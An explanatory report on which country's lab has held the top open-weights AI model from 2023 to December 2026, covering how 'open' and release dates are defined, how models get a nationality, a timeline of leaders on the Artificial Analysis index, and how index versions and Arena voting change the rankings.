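# Which country's lab has held the top open-weights AI model

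## What counts as the top open-weights model, and how it gets a nationality

In early December 2026, the highest-scoring AI model that anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is well behind. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) put the two about three months apart in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Meta's Llama models held the top place first, and Chinese labs took it later. Any such ranking depends on what its compiler accepts as "open", the day from which a model counts, and how the compiler assigns each model to a country.

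### Open weights, open source and API access

A language model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training. If the developer publishes those numbers, the model is open-weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it and train it further. The hardware needed can be substantial. The weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, took up 1.56 terabytes when Moonshot released them (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner. Customers reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers.

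Most open-weights models are also available through an API, often several. On the day K3's weights came out, Willison counted seven companies already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, most of them at Moonshot's price. Those companies could run K3 themselves, which they couldn't do with a closed model.

Openness also varies among models from the same lab. The research group Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August 2025, as open weights, but lists the company's GPT-5, released two days later, as available only by API. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch lists Qwen3.7-Max as API-only.

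"Open source" is, strictly, a narrower term. In ordinary software it means that the author publishes the source code, which other programmers need to rebuild and change the program. Weights alone do not allow that, since nobody can retrain a model from scratch without knowing what went into it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. Usage is looser. The testing firm Artificial Analysis treats the two terms as synonyms in its *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which counts any model with downloadable weights. Moonshot sticks to "open weight", which Willison commends.

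Artificial Analysis (2025) has also tried to measure the degrees in between with its Openness Index, which it launched on 1 December 2025. A model can earn up to 6 points for availability, with 3 for access to the weights and 3 for the licence. It can earn up to 12 for transparency, with 6 for the training data and 6 for the training method. Each of those 6 covers both what the developer discloses and the terms on which others may use it. The firm rescales the total out of 18 to a score from 0 to 100.

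On this scale a model with downloadable weights earns 3 points for access and a closed model with an ordinary API earns 2. The difference that decides whether a model can compete for "top open model" is therefore worth one point in eighteen. Most of the other points are for openness about data and methods. Artificial Analysis has fourteen models tied for first at 89, each with full marks for availability and 10 out of 12 for transparency. They come from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, scores 6. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights and a permissive licence but disclosed very little else about them. When the index came out, Artificial Analysis remarked that this was the usual pattern. There were plenty of strong open-weights models, many of the leading ones Chinese,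 but labs released data and methodology much less often.

### What the licences allow

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, shows how far a leading model can be from the top of that index. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, Moonshot disclosed neither the model's training data nor its training methods. The weights are free to download under a modified version of the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence. The modification requires a company to credit the model if its product has more than 100 million monthly active users or brings in more than $20 million a month. Moonshot's version of this clause for an earlier model required the company to show the name "Kimi K2" prominently in the product's interface.

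That requirement is light and applies to few companies. Moonshot tightened the terms with K3 in July 2026. Under the K3 licence, which Willison quotes, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. The threshold is still $20 million, but it now covers a year instead of a month and includes the revenue of the whole corporate group. The old terms only required companies above the threshold to display a name. Amazon also wrote its own licence for Ergo. According to Paul (2026), in *Amazon launches Ergo*, users may modify and redistribute the model and put it in commercial products if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy.

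It is not obvious when such conditions make a model "restricted". Epoch AI, which divides open weights into unrestricted and restricted use, files Kimi K2 Thinking under restricted and Kimi K2.6 under unrestricted, though the two licences set the same revenue and user thresholds. A ranking that admitted only unrestricted models would inherit such inconsistencies. The usual practice is to ignore the licence. Artificial Analysis, for example, classes K3 as open weights and notes separately that commercial use comes with restrictions.

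### The day a model starts to count

The leader on a given date is the highest-scoring model released by that date. An open-weights model counts as released once its weights can be downloaded, because until then it is closed in practice. This hardly mattered for years because, according to *哎呀，一般一般，全球第三* (2026) in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, Chinese labs customarily put a model online and opened its weights on the same day. Moonshot broke with this custom in July 2026.

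Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July and promised the weights for the 27th. Axios called the model "open-weight" in its headline, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, but reported further down that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) published a score for K3 well above that of any open model and said K3 would lead once its weights were out. Until then, the best model anyone could download was GLM-5.2, from another Beijing lab, Z.ai. The weights arrived on Monday 27 July, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported. Accounts differ by a day on the length of the interval. 南风窗 counts ten days, which fits the launch date of 17 July given in Krywko's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). The dates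 probably differ because it was already Friday in Beijing.

The same thing happened in the autumn. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model on 23 October. It was available immediately by app and API, with the weights to follow by 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called it a "soon-to-be" open model. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, likewise expected it to become the top open model only when the weights came out. Moonshot released them on 4 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day.

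In both intervals, the choice of date changes which lab was on top but not which country. GLM-5.2 is Chinese, and so were the open models that K3.1 Pro was about to displace, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The date has more effect on measurements of lag. Raschka, who dates open models by the release of their weights, found K3.1 Pro 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. Using 23 October instead would cut that to 52. He also gives a figure of 93 days, the age of that closed model's score on 3 December. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) mixes up the two figures, saying that Kimi caught up "within 93 days" when it took 64.

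Closed models have a similar problem. Epoch AI keeps two date columns, and for OpenAI's o3 they are almost four months apart, with publication in December 2024 and the version customers could use in April 2025. With open weights, there is a further risk that the developer never releases the weights it promised. Mozilla's chart of 1 September 2026 has a separate category for such models, "Weights promised, not shipped". Alibaba announced in July that it would open its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, and Artificial Analysis later listed the model as available to download. If Alibaba had changed its mind, a ranking by announcement date would have counted Qwen3.8 as an open model even though its weights were never released.

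### How a model gets a country

Rankings normally list a model under the country where its developer is headquartered. Kimi counts as Chinese because Moonshot is in Beijing, and Ergo counts as American because Amazon is in Seattle. Epoch AI accurately labels this column in its data "Country (of organization)". The label doesn't show where a model was trained or who is running a given copy. For example, Epoch lists China as the country for Kimi K2.5 served by Fireworks and GLM-4.7 served by Together, although both hosting companies are American.

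The rule works well when one organisation trains a model from scratch, but it is harder to apply when a lab starts from somebody else's weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, published its reasoning model R1 together with several smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. For two of them, DeepSeek took Meta's Llama models and trained them further on text that R1 had written. The architecture and starting weights were therefore American, but DeepSeek's training added the reasoning skill that made the models worth downloading. The rule counts them as Chinese because their publisher has its headquarters in China. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* points out that the licence of an original model can limit what anyone may do with models derived from it, and Meta's terms still applied to these two.

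NVIDIA did something similar when it trained Llama models further and published them under its own Nemotron name. The model is American either way, but the lab changes, so anyone counting how long Meta led would have to decide whether a Llama-based Nemotron was Meta's model or NVIDIA's. There is also a reverse of the DeepSeek case. Xinhua reports that Singapore's government-backed AI programme built its latest regional model on Alibaba's Qwen, which makes the model Singaporean by headquarters but Chinese by descent.

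A lab can also distil a rival's model without touching its weights, by training on answers collected through an API. 南风窗 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI accused Moonshot of building K3 this way, and dismisses the charge as baseless. K3 would be Chinese even if the charge were true, because the headquarters rule doesn't depend on where training text came from. The question of borrowed weights does not arise for the two current leaders, since Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training its own K3 and Amazon, according to Paul, pretrained Ergo itself.

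Google DeepMind is hard to classify by headquarters because its head office is in London but it belongs to a Californian company. One could reasonably list it under Britain, the United States or both. Epoch AI lists only the United States in its entries for the recent Gemini models and the open-weights Gemma 4 31B, so in practice the parent company's location determines the country.

A chart that covers only the United States and China leaves out labs in other countries. The best known is Mistral, in Paris. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, it included Mistral Large 4 among the open-weights models it compared. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of office-software tasks, Mistral Large 4 scored below Ergo but above Meta's Muse Spark Open. Leaving out Mistral does not change which model is first, but it removes a competitor that beats some of the American entries, and a reader might take "best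 outside China" to mean "best American" when nobody has checked. The Institute of Foundation Models, in the United Arab Emirates, makes the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2 and are among the fourteen models at the top of the Openness Index. Six of those fourteen are Emirati or Swiss and none is Chinese, so a two-country chart of openness would omit nearly half of the leaders.

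### Three comparisons under one name

People use "the gap" to mean at least three things. One is the distance between the best Chinese open-weights model and the best American one, currently K3.1 Pro and Ergo. This comparison includes only models whose developers published the weights, so it leaves out the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Another is the distance between the best open-weights model and the best closed model. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) placed Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, then tied for the open lead, a few points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models compared can come from the same country, as they did when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and the best open and closed models were all American.

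The broadest comparison is between the best Chinese model and the best American model of any kind, open or closed. People who ask which country is ahead in AI usually want this comparison. When the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, people can easily mistake the gap between open and closed models for the gap between the two countries. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, and Tom's Hardware presented this as a Chinese lag behind American models under the headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

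The two distances differ whenever the best Chinese model can't be downloaded. This was the case between 23 October and 4 November 2026, when K3.1 Pro trailed only Claude Opus 5.5 on the scores Willison cites but was still available only through Moonshot. It may also have been the case earlier in the year, since Epoch AI rates Alibaba's API-only Qwen3.7-Max half a point above the open GLM-5.2, though that difference is far smaller than the margin of error on either score. None of these comparisons include models that labs keep entirely private, and Raschka cautions that some labs may have privately reached a given score well before the public date.

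## Who has led on the Artificial Analysis index since 2023

Artificial Analysis ranks models by its Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. The firm adds harder benchmarks as models score highly on the old ones, which changes every model's score, so scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 51 on version 2, 18 on version 4.0, and 14 by August 2026, although its weights hadn't changed.

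The table lists the open-weights leaders with their scores from about the time they led. A dash marks early models that Artificial Analysis charted without printing a score.

| Led from | Model | Lab | Country | Score | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama 65B | Meta | United States | – | 2 |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | United States | – | 2 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | United States | – | 2 |
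| November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | China | – | 2 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | China | 46 | 2 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | China | 60 | 2 |
| Early April 2025 | Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra 253B | NVIDIA | United States | 61 (probably) | 2 |
| Late April 2025 | Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | China | 62 | 2 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek | China | 68 | 2 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3 235B 2507 | Alibaba | China | 64 | 2 (revised) |
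| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | China | 67 | 3 |
| By January 2026 | GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | China | 42 | 4.0 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | China | 47 | 4.0 |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | China | 50 | 4.0 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, soon tied with MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Moonshot AI; Xiaomi | China | 54 | 4.0 |
| By July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | 51 | 4.1 |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 57 | 4.1 |
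| 21 September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 46 | 4.3 |
| By 27 October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, tied with GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek; Z.ai | China | 32 | 5 |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 46 | 5 |

### How Meta lost first place

Meta gave the first Llama to researchers in February 2023 and followed it in July with Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially. The scores for this period are retrospective and come from Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), a review of Chinese labs written in the second quarter of 2025. The firm estimated some of them from the companies' own claims. It charted only American and Chinese models, so the chart omits Mixtral, a strong rival to Llama 2 that the French lab Mistral released in December 2023. Google's Gemma 7B and xAI's Grok-1 are on the American line between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so one of them may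 have been ahead of Meta for a while in early 2024.

Meta's lead was clearest in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1 405B. By Raschka's measure, a closed model had first reached the same level only 71 days earlier. DeepSeek's R1 drew far more attention when it was released six months later, but it was 130 days behind the first closed model to reach its level.

Artificial Analysis dates the lead's move from the United States to China to November 2024, when Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview passed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. QwQ had about a twelfth as many parameters, but it had the advantage of being a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of working before answering, which Llama 3.1 was not. Such working helps a great deal in mathematics, science and programming, which made up most of the seven tests in version 2 of the index.

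Excluding the preview model's score moves the date by a month, to December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. V3 scored 46 without reasoning, which was also more than any Llama model at the time. DeepSeek then trained V3 to reason, producing R1, which scored 60 in January 2025. More training on the same architecture raised R1's score to 68 in May. Artificial Analysis said this update made DeepSeek the "undisputed open weights leader" and tied it for second place among AI labs worldwide.

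The firm said Chinese labs led because they often published the weights of their flagship models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did not. That left Meta as the main American contender, and its next release was disappointing.

### Llama 4, Nemotron and gpt-oss

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its larger model, Maverick, scored 51 on version 2 of the index, below the 53 of DeepSeek's March update to V3. The two are comparable because neither is a reasoning model. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored 60. Meta did not release another model for a year.

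NVIDIA did better that month with an older Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, which it cut down to 253 billion parameters, trained to reason and released as Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra. In Artificial Analysis' chart of open reasoning models, Nemotron Ultra appears to score 61, and the January version of R1 scores 60. If that reading is right, an American model led for about three weeks, until Alibaba released Qwen3 235B, which scored 62, at the end of April.

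On the index as it stood at the time, the claim that China has led since November 2024 probably needs an exception for most of April 2025, when an American model was one point ahead. That margin is small, and Artificial Analysis did not treat it as a change of leader, writing instead that R1 had consolidated the Chinese lead. The American lead also disappears in version 4.0 of the index, where Artificial Analysis names the March update of DeepSeek V3 as the best open model of that spring.

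The next serious American entry was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent American open-weights model but ranked it behind models from DeepSeek and Alibaba (quoted in Willison, 2025). The firm had by then revised version 2 of its index, which lowered DeepSeek's R1-0528 from 68 to 59, and Alibaba's July update of Qwen3 235B led with 64. gpt-oss-120b had the advantage of being much smaller than either Chinese model, and the firm called it the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100, NVIDIA's standard data-centre chip of the time.

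The record is least settled for the following three months, because Artificial Analysis moved to version 3 of the index partway through. The next clear leader is Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025 and which scored 67. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, the model generated 140 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to complete the index, more than any other model Artificial Analysis had tested.

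### Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi trade places

Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of its index in January 2026. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Z.ai's GLM-4.7 was the top open model on it, with a score of 42. Moonshot's K2.5 took first place among open models on January 27. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026) noted that it was the first open leader to accept images as input. K2.5 led for about two weeks, until Z.ai released GLM-5.

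According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026), Moonshot's K2.6 scored 54 on the index on 20 April, three points below the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all scored 57. Within days, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro also scored 54 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 52. Artificial Analysis found that the ten best open models all came from Chinese labs. The two best from elsewhere were Google's Gemma 4 31B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, both far smaller than the Chinese leaders. No American lab then offered an open model comparable in size to K2.6, which has a trillion parameters.

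Z.ai led again by July. Its GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 of the index, while K2.6 and V4 Pro both scored 44. Kimi K3 then scored 57, which put it third among all models, open or closed, when Artificial Analysis tested it. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* judged that open models had not been so close to the state of the art since Llama 3 in 2024. Size was part of the reason, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion.

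K3 took the lead when Moonshot released its weights on 27 July. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro displaced it on 21 September (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*), scoring 46 on version 4.3 of the index to K3's 44. 凤凰网's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026) also lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max among the models that MiMo-V2.6-Pro passed. Qwen3.8 Max may therefore have been ahead of K3 for part of August or September, though the lead would have stayed in China, moving from Beijing to Hangzhou.

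Xiaomi rose quickly. In mid-2025 its main entry was a small reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, from a lab run by Luo Fuli, whom Xiaomi had hired away from DeepSeek. Its later V2.6 model ranked first of 114 large open-weights models, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*. V2.6 matched xAI's closed Grok 4.7 on the index and cost $0.13 per task, against $3.74 for Grok. According to 凤凰网, Luo attributed V2.6 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer's software rewards successful attempts. Luo's team of a few dozen people put all its computing power into one reinforcement learning run, which Luo thought was probably the largest yet for an open model.

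Xiaomi did not lead for long. DeepSeek followed with V4.1 Flash 1017, whose suffix stands for 17 October. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October, that model and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied for first among open-weights models with a score of 32. It is unclear whether DeepSeek had already passed Xiaomi on version 4.3 in the ten days before.

By then Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 on version 5, fourteen points above the two leaders, but had not yet released its weights. On version 4.3 it scored 55, against 44 for K3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The gain came mostly from tasks that take many steps with tools. Franzen reports that its score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions.

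K3.1 Pro took the lead when its weights came out on 4 November and still held it on 3 December. Raschka gives it 337 on the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis' separate scale for comparing models over time, and gives 323 to Amazon's Ergo, which was released two days earlier.

### Meta closes its best models

Until 2026, Meta released all its main models with open weights. On 8 April that year it released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and nobody outside the company could download it. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model a score of 52 on the index, which put Meta back among the leading labs after a year of relative quiet. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* called the closed release a pivot away from Meta's open strategy, though The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* noted that later releases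 might be different.

Meta had signaled the change in July 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a letter on "personal superintelligence" that more capable systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. A year earlier, he had been the industry's most prominent advocate of open models.

In August 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave the model a score of 35, five points above Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is about the same size. Meta's closed flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 57.

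A much larger open model followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters that can run on two Apple desktop computers. The company wrote that it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models", and that it had given this version extra safety training because open weights bring considerations of their own. The licence lets many developers, but not all, use the model for free.

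Meta had just launched its best model, Muse Wonder, but kept it closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons. In October, Muse Wonder came within nine points of the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, on GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which both scored above 1,850. Meta's statements and releases amount to a policy of publishing models from below its top tier, which makes it hard for Meta to regain the open lead while Moonshot publishes its best.

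Meta's claim to have the best American open model was also short-lived, and may never have been right. The closest rival to its Muse Spark Open was Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, a San Francisco start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. When Amazon compared open models for the launch of Ergo, Inkling 2 Small beat Muse Spark Open by 67.3 to 56.6 on DeepSWE, a programming test, and by a wider margin on Amazon's private software tasks. Muse Spark Open won by 49.7 to 45.6 on AutomationBench-AA. That result deserves some weight because it comes from an independent leaderboard, while Amazon ran the other two tests itself. Ergo beat both models on all three tests.

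### The standings in mid-November 2026

Artificial Analysis' comparison page gave these scores on version 5.0.1, about two weeks before Amazon released Ergo.

| Model | Lab | Country | Score | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 46 | 2.8 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | China | 33 | 552 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 | 753 billion |
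| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 31 | 594 billion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 30 | 1 trillion |
| Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | InclusionAI | China | 30 | 560 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 | 1.1 trillion |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | 20 | 27 billion |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models | United Arab Emirates | 18 | 375 billion |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | United States | 18 | 501 billion |
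| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA | United States | 14 | 120 billion |

Artificial Analysis shows only some models there. Muse Spark Open is missing, so Inkling 2 Small may not have been the best American model that month.

Even so, the Chinese lead in these scores came mostly from Moonshot. Its K3.1 Pro scored fifteen points above the top American model, Inkling 2 Small, and thirteen above DeepSeek's model, with about five times as many parameters as either. Without Moonshot, China would have led by only two points, 33 to 31, with a model of nearly the same size. China also had more labs near the top, with four scoring between 30 and 33. The next American model after Inkling 2 Small was Reflection's Beam, thirteen points lower.

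Ergo, an American model, may since have taken second place. In Amazon's comparison, it beat GLM-5.3 by 74.2 to 69.5 on DeepSWE and by 70.0 to 62.2 on AutomationBench-AA. Those two charts do not include DeepSeek's model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Amazon measured 21.3% for Ergo, and Artificial Analysis had measured 13% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October.

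## How the choice of test changes who leads

Most of these standings come from one firm's weighted average of test scores. Other rankings use people's votes on models' answers, or a single ability score estimated from many different tests. Chinese open-weights models have come first by all three methods. The methods disagree more often about which Chinese lab leads than about which country does. For a few days in April 2025, an American model led on votes because people had voted on a different version from the one its developer released.

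### What the Intelligence Index measures

Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index (November 2026) averages nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sorts them into four categories, each weighted 25%.

| Category | Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce the files for long business projects |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Run office workflows across several apps |
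| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Make changes to real open-source software |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete command-line tasks |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out scientific research workflows |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems |
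| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Recall facts, and decline to answer when unsure |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer expert academic questions |

Five of these tests, with 60% of the weight, are agentic, meaning the model works through many steps with tools instead of answering once. On FrontierCode, it has up to 500 turns to change a piece of software, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. Staying reliable over long tasks therefore matters much more than it did in early 2025, when the index consisted of exam questions and programming problems.

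The index is mainly in English. Artificial Analysis tests other languages separately, so a Chinese lab gains nothing here if its model writes better Chinese than its rivals do. Several of the tests use language models as judges, all from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For AA-Briefcase, the firm uses a panel of judges from all three companies to reduce any favouritism towards a judge's own family of models. Any remaining bias would mostly help those companies' closed models, so it should have little effect on whether Moonshot or Amazon leads.

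Artificial Analysis has published thirteen versions of the index since February 2025, including four in September 2026. Version 2.1 lasted one day. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) listed seven tests for version 2. None of them remains in its original form, though HLE-Diamond is a revised selection from one, Humanity's Last Exam.

One reason for the changes is that models outgrow the tests. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, version 4.0 of the index lowered the top scores from 73 to about 50. Another reason is that labs can train their models to do well on tests whose questions are public. Artificial Analysis raised the weight on tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45% in version 4.3, and to more than half in version 5.

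### Kimi K3.1 Pro falls from 55 to 46

Four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, version 5 of the test replaced version 4.3.2. The table compares the model's scores on both versions with those of leading closed models. For the closed models, the version 4.3.2 scores are those Willison cited on the day of the announcement, and the version 5 scores are those Google DeepMind published.

| Model | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5 | Change |
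|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 49 | −4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 59 | – |

Under the new tests, Kimi went from two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to eleven behind, although neither model had changed. Its distance from the best closed model grew from three points to thirteen. Nine of those ten extra points come from the change of tests, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions. The tenth comes from Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released after Kimi's announcement. In December, EconoTimes put Kimi eleven to twelve points behind the top closed models, which fits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 but leaves out Carbon. Artificial Analysis had reported in November that Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored slightly higher than Carbon.

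Version 5 moved 30% of the index's weight from office tasks, scientific programming and reading long documents to FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. Kimi may be weaker at long software and research tasks than at the tasks they replaced, or Moonshot may have tuned the model to the kinds of test in the older version. Kimi's drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon lost points too.

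Kimi's advantage over Xiaomi's open-weights MiMo-V2.6-Pro grew from nine points on version 4.3 of the test (55 to 46) to sixteen on version 5 (46 to 30). Kimi's 55 never counted as the top open-weights score, because version 4.3 was out of use by the time Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November.

### New versions can reorder old models

Artificial Analysis can also change who led in the past by running a new version of its index on old models. On version 2, DeepSeek's R1 was seven points ahead of the March 2025 update of DeepSeek's V3, but on version 4.0 the update scored 22 and overtook R1. R1's long reasoning had helped most with competition mathematics and programming puzzles, and version 4.0 had dropped several tests of that kind. Both models are DeepSeek's, so the swap doesn't change the leading lab or country.

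The next version did change the leading lab. On version 4.0, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had been slightly ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in June, V4 Pro scored 44 and shared first place with M3, from the Shanghai lab MiniMax, while Kimi K2.6 scored 43 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 42. The lead changed again when version 5 came out in October. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had been first among open models on version 4.3, but it scored below Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on version 5. In both cases the differences were a few points at most, and all the labs were Chinese.

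The choice of index version could change which country led in August 2025. The version in use at the time ranked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b behind models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Version 4.0 may rank it ahead of every Chinese open model then available, which would mean the United States briefly regained the lead by the later standard. This is plausible because version 4.0 removed tests on which the Chinese models had done well and added tests of office work and factual reliability, but it is unconfirmed. Epoch AI's scale, which draws on a different collection of tests, suggests that China kept the lead.

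### Votes on Arena

Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, doesn't use a fixed set of questions. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena then calculates ratings that best fit all the votes. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

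A lead of 400 points means winning ten votes for every one lost, but most leads are far smaller. In February 2026, *GLM-5 Scales Up* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5 was the top open-weights model in Code Arena, the site's section for programming, with 1449 points to 1447 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. By the formula, GLM-5 should win 50.3% of votes against Kimi K2.5. It would take more than 100,000 direct votes to distinguish that from an even split with 95% confidence, so the ranking could not show which Beijing lab was ahead. The best closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a much clearer lead. With 1567 points, it should win about 66% of votes against GLM-5.

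On Arena's main text ranking, a Chinese lab held the lead among open-weights models by January 2025 at the latest, when DeepSeek's R1 reached third place among all models. That is close to the date on the Intelligence Index, and the agreement is some evidence that the date is about right because the two methods have little in common.

Counting only released weights, the United States did not regain the lead when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second overall and first among open models. But that rating was for an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, and Meta had not released its weights. Arena changed its policies and said Meta should have made this clearer. It then added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd.

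Later that month, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They found that Arena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best result, and they counted 27 from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest-rated would beat their true level by about two standard errors through luck alone. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's voting data, while 83 open-weights models together had received 29.7%. A company can use that data to learn what voters like.

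Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors, that any developer could submit models for testing, and that submitting more models than other developers was not unfair to them. It also pointed out that it keeps collecting new votes after a model's release. New votes correct for a lucky score, but not for a model that suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users. If the tested and released versions differ, the new votes don't correct the score until somebody notices the difference. Maverick fell about thirty places, which is far too many to be due to luck.

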